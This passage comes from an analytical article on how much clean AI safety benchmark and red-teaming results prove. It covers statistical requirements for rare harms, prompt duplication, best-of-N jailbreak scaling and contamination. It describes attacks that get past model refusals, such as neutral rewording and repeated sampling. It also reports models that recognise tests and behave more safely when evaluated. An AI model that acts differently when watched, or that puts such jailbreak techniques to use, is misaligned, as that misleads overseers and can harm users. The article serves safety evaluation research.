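The upper bound is a near-worst case, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use 95% upper bounds to be cautious can make worse decisions when their calculations need a realistic estimate. A neutral starting assumption doesn't solve the problem. After 520 clean prompts, two standard ones give average estimates of 0.19% and 0.10%, a twofold difference that comes entirely from the choice of assumption. The paper recommends using whatever else is known about the risk and considering the full range of uncertainty.

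### How much a clean result should change a belief

Someone deciding whether to release a model usually wants to compare two possibilities. Kaur compares a worrying harm rate, *p*, with an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by its chance at the acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence for either rate, and a ratio close to 0 means it is strong evidence for the safer one. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.07, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the worrying rate about a 7% chance. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

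Kaur chose the half-rate comparison because safety reports most often claim improvements of 50%, but the mathematics doesn't require it. If the acceptable rate were practically zero, the ratio at a worrying rate of 0.1% would be 0.59 rather than 0.77, which is still weak evidence. If the acceptable rate were only a tenth lower than the worrying one, a test would need about five times as many prompts to separate them. With any of these choices, rare harms remain much harder to rule out than common ones.

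The choice of acceptable rate matters more when the test finds a failure. In 520 prompts, a tester should expect about five failures at a worrying rate of 1% and about 2.6 at an acceptable rate of 0.5%. One failure is closer to the lower figure, so by this method a single harmful reply counts in the model's favour, by a factor of about seven. The calculation is correct, but it only compares a rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%. For instructions on making a biological weapon, nobody would call one failure in 200 acceptable. If the acceptable rate were one in 100,000, the same single failure would favour the worrying rate by a factor of more than five.

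Kaur also distinguishes how often a model fails from whether it can produce the harmful output at all. One reproducible failure practically proves that it can, while a clean result provides very little evidence either way, however many prompts the test contained.

### Why rare harms need so many prompts

A clean result is informative only if an unsafe model would probably have failed somewhere in the test. The expected number of failures is *n* × *p*. When the harm becomes ten times rarer, the test needs ten times as many prompts to keep that number the same, which is why the required size grows as 1/*p*. For the half-rate comparison, pushing the likelihood ratio down to a target τ takes approximately

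n ≈ 2 × ln(1/τ) / p

prompts. Kaur calculates the following exact requirements, assuming independent prompts and no failures.

| What a clean result would achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model with this rate less than a 5% chance of looking clean | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
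| Cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right target depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator might start with even odds and consider releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and would then need the target in the bottom row. AdvBench misses that target even at a harm rate of 1 in 100, though it meets the other three in that column. At 1 in 10,000, it falls far short of all four.

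Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone could feasibly run. At that limit, a clean result can't even halve the odds that a model has a harmful behaviour rarer than about 1 in 72,000 prompts. The limit is a guess about budgets, and OpenAI has already analysed more than a million conversations in one study. But raising the limit tenfold only allows testing for harms ten times rarer, and some catastrophic harms could be rarer still.

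No one knows how rare these failures are. The paper assumes its harm rates, using published estimates as a rough guide, and does not claim that any particular chemical or biological risk is too rare to test for. The rate also depends on the judge. A judge that flags borderline replies finds more failures, which may make a category testable when it would not be with a more lenient judge. However, the test then measures a broader and perhaps milder kind of harm.

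Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. The chance is 22.6% with AdvBench and 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 text prompts. If a developer reports that a new model is no worse than the last one on either set, the harm rate could still have doubled from 0.5% to 1%, because the test would probably have missed the change.

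### Similar prompts carry less information

All these figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark authors often write several versions of the same request. AdvBench, for example, contains many near-duplicates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry about as much information:

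n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Each prompt counts as a separate observation if ρ is 0, while a whole family counts as a single prompt if ρ is 1.

Suppose a 520-prompt benchmark consists of 52 families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the effective size is 274. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the harm rate after a clean result roughly doubles, from 0.57% to about 1.1%. This is an approximation, because the correction was designed for estimating averages, not for counts of zero. A fuller model, in which each family has its own harm rate, gives about 0.8%, which is still higher than the bound for 520 independent prompts.

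The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.896 across 30 models. Its thousands of questions therefore provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, so three leading models with nearly equal scores can't be ranked. Questions built mechanically from a rule may be more alike than harmful requests are, so the figure doesn't apply directly to safety tests.

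*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the scores to estimate the correlation within each cluster. That works when some replies are harmful and others are not. After a clean run, every score is the same and the data contain no information about the correlation, so testers have to estimate it from another model's results or assume a cautious value.

Repeated sampling creates a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 held-out prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in total. Kaur points out that the card gives the share of prompts that drew a bad reply but not the share of replies that were bad, although replies are what users receive. If one bad reply was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20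 bad replies.

### What an unsuccessful red-teaming campaign shows

Red-teaming can also end without a finding. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, states, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This result is more reassuring the more likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one existed.

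Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to cover this case. The calculation now needs the chance that the campaign would succeed against an unsafe model, *q₁*, and the chance that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one, *q₀*. After *n* campaigns without success, the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

A red-teaming campaign counts as one trial when the tester adjusts each message to the model's last reply, because the messages then depend on one another. An expert who sends a hundred such messages has still run only one trial, and counting them as a hundred would make the evidence of safety look far stronger than it is. A second trial requires another tester who starts again knowing nothing of the first attempt.

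If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure gives a likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Someone who began with even odds should then put a 10% chance on the model being unsafe. This failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, which could happen if the judge counted almost any reply as harmful. A failure is then two thirds as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one (0.1/0.15), so one failure lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 40%. Five independent failures lower it only to 12%. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish this campaign from the previous one, because both succeed against 90% of unsafe models.

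These percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. Testers can estimate *q₁* by attacking a model they know to be unsafe. Developers often have such a model, but Kaur finds that they almost never report the results of attacking it. Estimating *q₀* is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough. The model under test may also detect the test and behave unusually well. If the unsafe reference model doesn't do the same, the campaign will seem better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones than it is.

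The instructions given to testers also affect the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the type of risk named in the instructions shifted the amount of harm testers drew out about as much as changing the model did. A campaign whose instructions never mentioned self-harm therefore has a low *q₁* for self-harm, however skilled its testers were.

A model may also avoid harm because it is unable to complete the harmful task. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that can operate software tools, checks for this by pairing harmful tasks with legitimate ones. Across 30 models and five languages, the models completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks. In the other 17.2% of cases, a model that did no harm on the paired task may have lacked the ability, and the next, more capable version could cause that harm.

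### How a small failure rate grows with persistence

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. A model that responds safely 99% of the time would therefore give harmful help to most people willing to ask a hundred times.

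Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but after a hundred attempts at each, only 43% of requests will have succeeded, and more attempts can't raise the figure above 50%.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this variation by assuming that the success chances of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a very low chance of success. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success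 rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Plain requests show the same effect without any attack. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put StrongREJECT's 313 questions to five open models. When they took only each model's single most predictable answer to each question, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the questions drew a harmful reply, depending on the model. When they sampled 10,000 answers to every question, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the questions drew at least one harmful reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. If each answer to every question had carried the same 1.6% chance of being harmful,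 nearly all the questions would have drawn a harmful reply, so about a quarter of them were much more resistant than the average suggests.

The highest figures may be partly due to errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe replies to a question. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges make mistakes. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that testing one reply per prompt, the normal practice in fixed benchmarks, can miss failures that anyone could find by repeating the question.

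Outside a laboratory, repeated attempts can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. Attackers learn from refusals, which raises their chance of success on later attempts. But account monitoring may catch a user who sends the same dangerous request a hundred times.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Kaur's limit on feasible testing assumes that testers count failures across independent trials. According to the paper, the limit would change if testers could elicit rare harms in a number of attempts that grew more slowly than 1/*p*. Several teams have found alternatives to simple counting, at least in restricted settings.

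One approach is importance sampling, in which Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals to make harmful replies more common, collect replies from the altered version, and then correct for the change. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a given harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. They estimated harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have by counting the original model's harmful replies.

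In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) took the idea further by retraining the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, even with the computation for retraining included. But they tested it only on two small models, and only on events whose true probability they could check, such as the appearance of particular words, not on harmful advice.

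Both methods need access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used only ordinary queries, as few as 200, to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. Their program generates artificial prompts and searches step by step among those that produce increasingly long replies. Answer length rises gradually, so the search can measure its progress, but refusals may not provide a similarly gradual signal. The estimated probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and the team warns against reading them as rates in actual use.

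Testers can also use a small set of queries to forecast the risk in a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even when the answer they saw was safe. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities rise as the sample grows. From 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The models were older versions of Claude, and the simulated attackers did not adapt.

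This work weakens Kaur's practical conclusion for developers, who have the model's weights and may be able to measure harms too rare for a benchmark to catch. It is less useful for estimating the risk from determined attackers, because all four methods estimate risk for a given prompt or a defined source of prompts, and an attacker may come up with a kind of prompt that those estimates don't cover.

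### Benchmark prompts and real user queries

Even a large test with independent prompts is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use if the users ask for different things. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur used two measures of similarity. One scored the overlap in words and short phrases, and the other used a small neural network that represents the meaning of a sentence as numbers. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The scores were 0.18 against 0.057 for wording and 0.19 against 0.055 for meaning.

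Ordinary traffic is mostly people asking for help with everyday tasks, so it isn't surprising that a list of requests for bombs and malware doesn't resemble it. The comparison therefore shows that a benchmark's failure rate isn't the failure rate that typical users experience, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur says so, and knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could settle the question. Kaur argues that building one should come before making the existing benchmarks bigger.

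To estimate harm in use from a benchmark score, a developer also needs to know how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues point out that a 1% failure rate matters far more in a category users ask about constantly than in one they rarely ask about.

Developers can avoid the mismatch by testing on their own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and most of the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of content that OpenAI forbids changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared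 with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before.

The simulation still made large errors, such as underestimating by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It was more accurate than assuming that rates would match the previous model's only where those rates had changed substantially. Williams and colleagues also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Since ordinary traffic contains few determined attackers, the method complements red-teaming but can't replace it.

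### What developers should report

Kaur proposes a template for reporting clean results, to be filled in separately for each model and each category of harm. Of its 22 fields, the most important ask for:

- the threat model, and whether the test was a fixed list or an adaptive campaign
- what counts as one trial, with the exact number of trials and failures
- the number of replies per prompt, and the correlation between similar prompts
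- the 95% upper bound, with and without an adjustment for that correlation
- the method's success rate against a known unsafe model and against a safe one
- how well the model's refusals hold up when the same request is reworded
- the strongest claim that the numbers support

For a harm too rare to test by counting, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

According to the paper, developers already hold all the data they need to fill in the template. They do have the counts and the simple upper bound, which any company could publish now. But it's doubtful that they have the success rate against a safe model, which Kaur elsewhere calls hard to estimate, or know how far the test prompts are from real attacks. A shorter template with only the number of trials, the number of failures and the definition of a trial would be easier to adopt and would still let outsiders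 calculate the simple upper bound.

Published disclosures rarely include even the exact numbers of failures and trials. In a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one measured outcome with both. None of the nine reported how strongly results on similar prompts were correlated. The newest dates from May 2025, so the review does not cover the longer system cards that developers have published since.

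## What fixed test sets contain

How much a clean result proves depends on the content of the prompts as well as their number. Golchin and Wetter of Labelbox, which sells labelled data to AI developers, examined the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench in a paper published in February 2026 and revised in April. They argue that real attackers hide their purpose and word their requests carefully. They found much repetition in the two test sets, and wording that reveals the purpose of the requests.

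### Alarming words and near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter combined AdvBench with HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours and picked out the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. They call many of these "triggering cues", expressions so openly negative that they tend to trigger refusals. Some cues, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft", are alarming in any context. Others, such as "without getting caught", consist of ordinary words that become incriminating in a harmful request.

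According to the paper, even minimally skilled criminals rarely write like this. That is plausible, but Golchin and Wetter didn't compare the prompts with a sample of real attacks. Their counts also show which expressions are most common, but not how many prompts contain one.

Researchers built both sets for work on automated attacks. Blunt wording isn't a fault in that work, because the sentence only describes the attacker's goal.

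Golchin and Wetter measured repetition by using a small neural network to score how similar each pair of prompts is in meaning, where 1 means the two are the same. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt in the set reached a chosen threshold. Over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to another at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% are almost exact copies at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

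The comparison with GSM8K probably exaggerates the problem. Mathematics problems run to several sentences and have varied stories, while such a program will rate short commands on a few criminal themes as similar even when the requests differ. Golchin and Wetter also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed threshold for "too similar". These objections are less convincing for the figures at 0.95 and above.

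HarmBench has much less duplication than AdvBench. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% of its prompts are duplicated, against 3.5% of a matching GSM8K sample. When the pair removed near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 for their own experiments, they kept all 200 HarmBench prompts but only 207 of AdvBench's 520. If each group of near-duplicates counts as one prompt, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after an AdvBench run with no failures rises from 0.57% to about 1.4%.

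### Ten models on reworded requests

Golchin and Wetter then tested whether models refuse these prompts because of their harm or their wording. They had a language model rewrite each request in neutral terms, often in an invented setting, with instructions to keep the original purpose and details. They gave both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Claude Sonnet. They also ran the test on StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the rewording, after removing 25 questions that it shares with AdvBench.

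| Test set | Prompts used | Mean attack success rate, original wording | Mean attack success rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench (standard) | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Every model showed the effect, and the lowest rate for any model on any reworded set was 70.5%. Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words cause most of the refusals, and that the test sets therefore overestimate safety.

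### How far the rewording result can be trusted

That conclusion holds only if the reworded requests ask for the same harm as the originals. The paper describes no human comparison of the two sets. The judge rated each answer against a description of the original harmful task, and was supposed to rate the answer as safer if the rewriting had lost the harmful purpose. This safeguard is reasonable, but it depends entirely on GPT-5.1, which both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. If GPT-5.1 fails to detect that a rewording has changed the purpose, it may make the same mistake when it grades the answer.

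The judge, GPT-5.1, also graded answers to the two versions under different instructions. For reworded requests, it had to consider whether even abstract or fictional information could be harmful if someone adapted it to the real world. Ideally, one set of instructions would have covered both versions. Still, a flat refusal should count as safe under either set, so the models must have answered far more of the reworded requests than the original ones, though it is less certain how many of those answers were dangerous.

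To count as a success, an answer also had to be practical, which meant that GPT-5.1 placed it in the top three of five levels of practicality. The lowest of these, "applicable", covers answers that need "noticeable interpretation or restructuring" and are "not immediately operational". Some of the successes may therefore be general ideas that a criminal would still have to turn into a plan. The requirement excluded very little. On AdvBench, it lowered the mean success rate from 88.16% to 87.54%. Nobody tested whether the answers would help a person do anything they couldn't have done with a search engine. In a small check by the HarmBench team, a search engine had been enough for half of the AdvBench requests.

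Three human experts rated 100 randomly chosen answers. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on safety 90% of the time and on practicality 94% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other less often, on average 82% of the time on safety and 77.33% on practicality. Golchin and Wetter take this as a sign that the judge is reliable.

The comparison favors the judge because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion. An average agreement of 82% among three people means they were unanimous on 73 of the 100 answers and split two to one on the other 27. The average expert sided with the majority 91% of the time, about as often as the judge did, though each expert's own vote helps form that majority, which raises the figure somewhat. Most of the sample also fell into one category. If 85 of the 100 answers were unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would agree with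 the experts 85% of the time.

None of this comes close to explaining a rise of 69 to 85 percentage points. Even if all ten disagreements about safety were harmless answers that GPT-5.1 had marked as unsafe, the attack success rates for the reworded requests would fall by only about ten points. The experiment is good evidence that a low attack success rate on these sets is a poor guide to how a model handles requests with the same aims in different words.

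Golchin and Wetter's reported results don't show how much of the models' compliance came from removing alarming words, because the rewriting also moved many requests into an invented setting. A model that refuses to plan a theft but describes one in a story may be responding to the fiction rather than to the missing words. They also suggest that developers' private safety tests probably rely on the same alarming words, since the developers had judged these models reasonably safe. This is a guess, because Golchin and Wetter had no access to those tests, some of which use disguised requests.

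### Test prompts in training data

A model can also score well on a public test because it was trained on the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Copies of a new benchmark appear on websites and in other datasets soon after its release, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), and developers then collect them along with the rest of the web. Restricting access does not fully prevent this, because questions can still leak through merged datasets or when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one that was trained on them.

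Contamination can raise scores considerably on tests of ability. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on about 13,700 examples that included three repetitions of six entire benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The contaminated copy averaged 53.27% on the six benchmarks, compared with 42.47% for the clean copy. On two of them, it also beat a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

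A model can pass a safety test without memorising answers if it learns to refuse requests like those in the test. Developers want models to learn this, and may deliberately train them on public prompts. But the score becomes misleading if the model learns to recognise the familiar requests rather than the harm they have in common.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers that companies use as filters, comparing their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of one of IBM's Granite Guardian models fell by only 6.5 points.

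Young suggests contamination as a possible cause, but the new prompts also differed in style. Many presented a harmful request as academic research or corporate business, while the public collections consisted largely of known jailbreaks and openly harmful requests. A classifier that had never seen the public prompts might still do worse on the new ones. A better test would use new prompts in the same style as the old ones, so that only their familiarity differed. The new set was also small, with only ten prompts in most categories. The 57-point drop is far too large to be chance and should worry anyone choosing a filter, but it is unclear how much contamination contributed.

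### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes recognize that a prompt comes from a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves more safely on prompts it recognizes as tests, its score will overstate how safely it behaves with the public.

Obvious test prompts make a model more likely to recognize that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal signals of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes separated test prompts from real use and correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. The model therefore holds information that distinguishes the two, though this alone doesn't show that the model uses that information when it responds.

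Other researchers check the reasoning that some models write before answering for statements that the prompt may be a test. Meta did this with its Muse Spark model and reported such statements in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from internal ones. These figures are from the summary of its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026). The report's detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, and Meta doesn't explain the difference.

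The detailed figure for public benchmarks is an equally weighted average of six tests. Their rates ranged from 6.8% to 35.8%, and the largest test had the lowest rate. Pooling all 14,880 runs gives 9.9%, about half the figure in the summary. For the three internal tests, pooling gives 1.2%. The public benchmarks prompted far more suspicion than the internal tests by any of these calculations.

Meta defined suspicion broadly, including ambiguous remarks that only raised the possibility that the scenario was a test. The model explicitly recognised a test in 3.9% of samples across all the public and internal evaluations. These evaluations measured things like honesty and cheating on impossible programming tasks. None was a list of harmful requests, so the figures can't be applied directly to AdvBench or HarmBench.

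Meta offers two explanations for the gap. Muse Spark's training data may have included public discussions of the benchmarks, in which case contamination would explain why it recognized the tests. Or the internal scenarios may have looked more realistic.

The company then compared runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it didn't. The difference was statistically significant in three of 20 evaluations, and suspicious runs scored better in all three. On a test of whether the model declines to answer when it lacks the necessary information, it correctly declined in 82% of suspicious runs and 57% of the others. But a question with an obvious trick is easier both to recognise as a test and to answer well. Meta calls the analysis preliminary and doesn't claim that suspicion caused the better scores.

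In studies of harmful requests, it is also hard to tell how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In data from *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), the refusal rate was 63.3% in runs where the model mentioned being tested and 36.3% in runs where it didn't. The most blatant requests probably prompt both more refusals and more remarks about tests, so some of this gap would exist even if recognising a test had no effect on behaviour.

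*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments that intervene in a model's reasoning, and their results conflict. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that this had little effect on the models' answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks did raise refusal rates in one model, Kimi K2.5. A third group trained models on invented documents about how safety tests are designed. Those models then got better safety scores without ever mentioning a test, so the effect can be absent from a model's written reasoning.

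In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs on sets of harmful requests that included StrongREJECT. They identified individual units in the network whose activity changed when a model made such a remark, then held 5,000 of these units at their usual level for text that didn't mention a test. Remarks about testing fell to at most 1.4% of runs, and QwQ-32B also refused less often.

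The drop does not prove that QwQ-32B had been refusing because it thought it was being tested, since refusals also fell in runs that would not have mentioned a test anyway, and remarks about testing accounted for only 4–10% of the drop. Many of the same units also push the model towards refusing. When Feng, Minegishi and colleagues preserved that push, about half of the lost refusals returned while remarks about testing stayed rare. An intervention meant to make a model less aware of tests can therefore also directly make it refuse less, which makes this kind of experiment difficult to interpret.

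Recognizing a test may also make a model look less safe than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. Test recognition is a good reason to doubt that a score carries over to real use, but current evidence doesn't show how much to correct the score, and it doesn't always show whether to raise or lower it.

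### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

Golchin and Wetter examined two test sets closely. Yu and colleagues found many of the same limitations in their 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 89% use fixed data, 68% rely on exchanges of one prompt and one reply, and 79% use pass or fail as their main measure. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Just 72 state which risks they leave out. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and describes the counts as indications of a trend rather than exact measurements.

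Yu and colleagues organise the gaps with a scheme from risk management that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. Of the benchmarks, 170 test known risks with prepared triggers. Another 33 search for new examples of an anticipated risk, as automated red-teaming does. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers tend to ignore, such as a model performing worse on unfamiliar data, and only two look for failures nobody has foreseen.

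The review makes ten recommendations to benchmark designers. The three on coverage are to document what a benchmark leaves out, use more open-ended searches, and treat known weaknesses of machine learning, including contamination, as safety problems. Another three are to consider how often people make each kind of request, how bad the harm would be, and how uncertain the result is. The last four, on measurement, are to define safety, record the exact versions of models and judges, draw on real conversations, and keep revising the test with help from the people the harms affect.

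For the frequency of requests, the team proposes a simple adjustment:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

One paper estimates how often Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, would fail to refuse a harmful request by multiplying the share of test requests it didn't refuse by the category's share of real queries. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, which makes up about 0.05% of real queries, so the estimate is about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which makes up 5.93% of queries, so the estimate is about one in 110. The paper prints a figure for sexual content about an eighth as large, and its figure for violence is also inconsistent with its inputs. Although the two refusal rates look fairly close, the estimated exposure is about 800 times higher for sexual content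 than for self-harm.

Such estimates depend heavily on how many people use a product. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Most of the difference arose because Yu and colleagues assumed that 59% of the teenagers used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. A public-health official might want that estimate, but it would mislead someone choosing the safer model.

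Yu and colleagues also advise treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in actual use. This is sensible for attackers who disguise their requests, but it is too strong as a general rule, because most users never ask for anything harmful and a finished product may have filters that the tested model lacked.

Some of the recommendations also conflict. A test that designers keep revising will stay closer to real use and suffer less from contamination, but scores from different years will no longer be comparable. Keeping exact records of each version reduces this problem but does not remove it.

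### The case for keeping fixed sets

Fixed sets remain popular largely because they are cheap and easy to repeat. A developer doesn't have to recruit anyone and can rerun the same prompts after an update to see whether it weakened the model's safeguards. Outside researchers can also check the result, which is rarely possible with a red-teaming session.

The lists are also useful as raw material for harder tests, even though their plain wording is a weakness. Meta, for example, used StrongREJECT as the basis for a test with automated attackers.

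A failure on a fixed set is informative because a user could get the same harmful answer without any skill. Golchin and Wetter found that a fast version of Grok 4 gave harmful answers to 36% of the original HarmBench requests, and Qwen2.5 7B to 21.5%. Those requests contained all the alarming words that should make them easy to refuse. A developer who saw such a result would have good reason to fix the model before paying for a red team.

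The same results show that plain requests can still separate weak models from stronger ones, at least on HarmBench, where attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 36%. On StrongREJECT, eight of the ten models were below 2%, which leaves little room to rank them. A good rank on plain requests also doesn't reliably carry over to disguised ones. GPT-4o tied for the lowest attack success rate on HarmBench's original wording, at 0.5%, but had the highest of all ten models on the reworded requests, at 89%.

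## The same questions asked plainly and in altered form

Golchin and Wetter's judge followed different instructions for plain and reworded requests, so part of the difference in scores could have come from the judge. In a stricter paired design, researchers change only the form of the request and keep the question, model, judge and judge's instructions the same. They then compare the two replies to each question.

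### How a paired comparison works

Pairing each plain request with a disguised version of it prevents differences between questions from distorting the result. If a tester sent 200 plain requests about fraud and 200 disguised requests about weapons, a lower safe rate on the second set might only mean that the model handles requests about weapons badly. Asking for the same 200 things in both sets rules out that explanation.

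A pair affects the result only if the model's two replies differ. Let *b* be the number of requests that the model handled safely when asked plainly but not in altered form, and let *c* be the number for which the reverse happened. With *n* pairs,

fall in safe rate = (b − c) / n

If altering 200 requests turns 60 safe responses unsafe and 10 unsafe responses safe, the safe rate falls by 50/200, or 25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Publishing both counts as well as the difference is useful because a large number of changes from unsafe to safe suggests that the alteration often confuses the model instead of persuading it.

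*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to a familiar sales technique, in which someone makes an excessive request first and then a smaller one. For each of nine models, it subtracts the rate of compliance with a request made on its own from the rate when the request follows a larger one. The margins of error account for repeated trials of the same item, and the significance tests account for the number of models. But the experiment presented its 601 harmful prompts only on their own, so the comparison doesn't show whether the technique makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

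The paper also notes that companies can update a hosted model without changing its name. Eight of the nine models in the experiment could be updated this way, so anyone who repeats the test later may be testing different models.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

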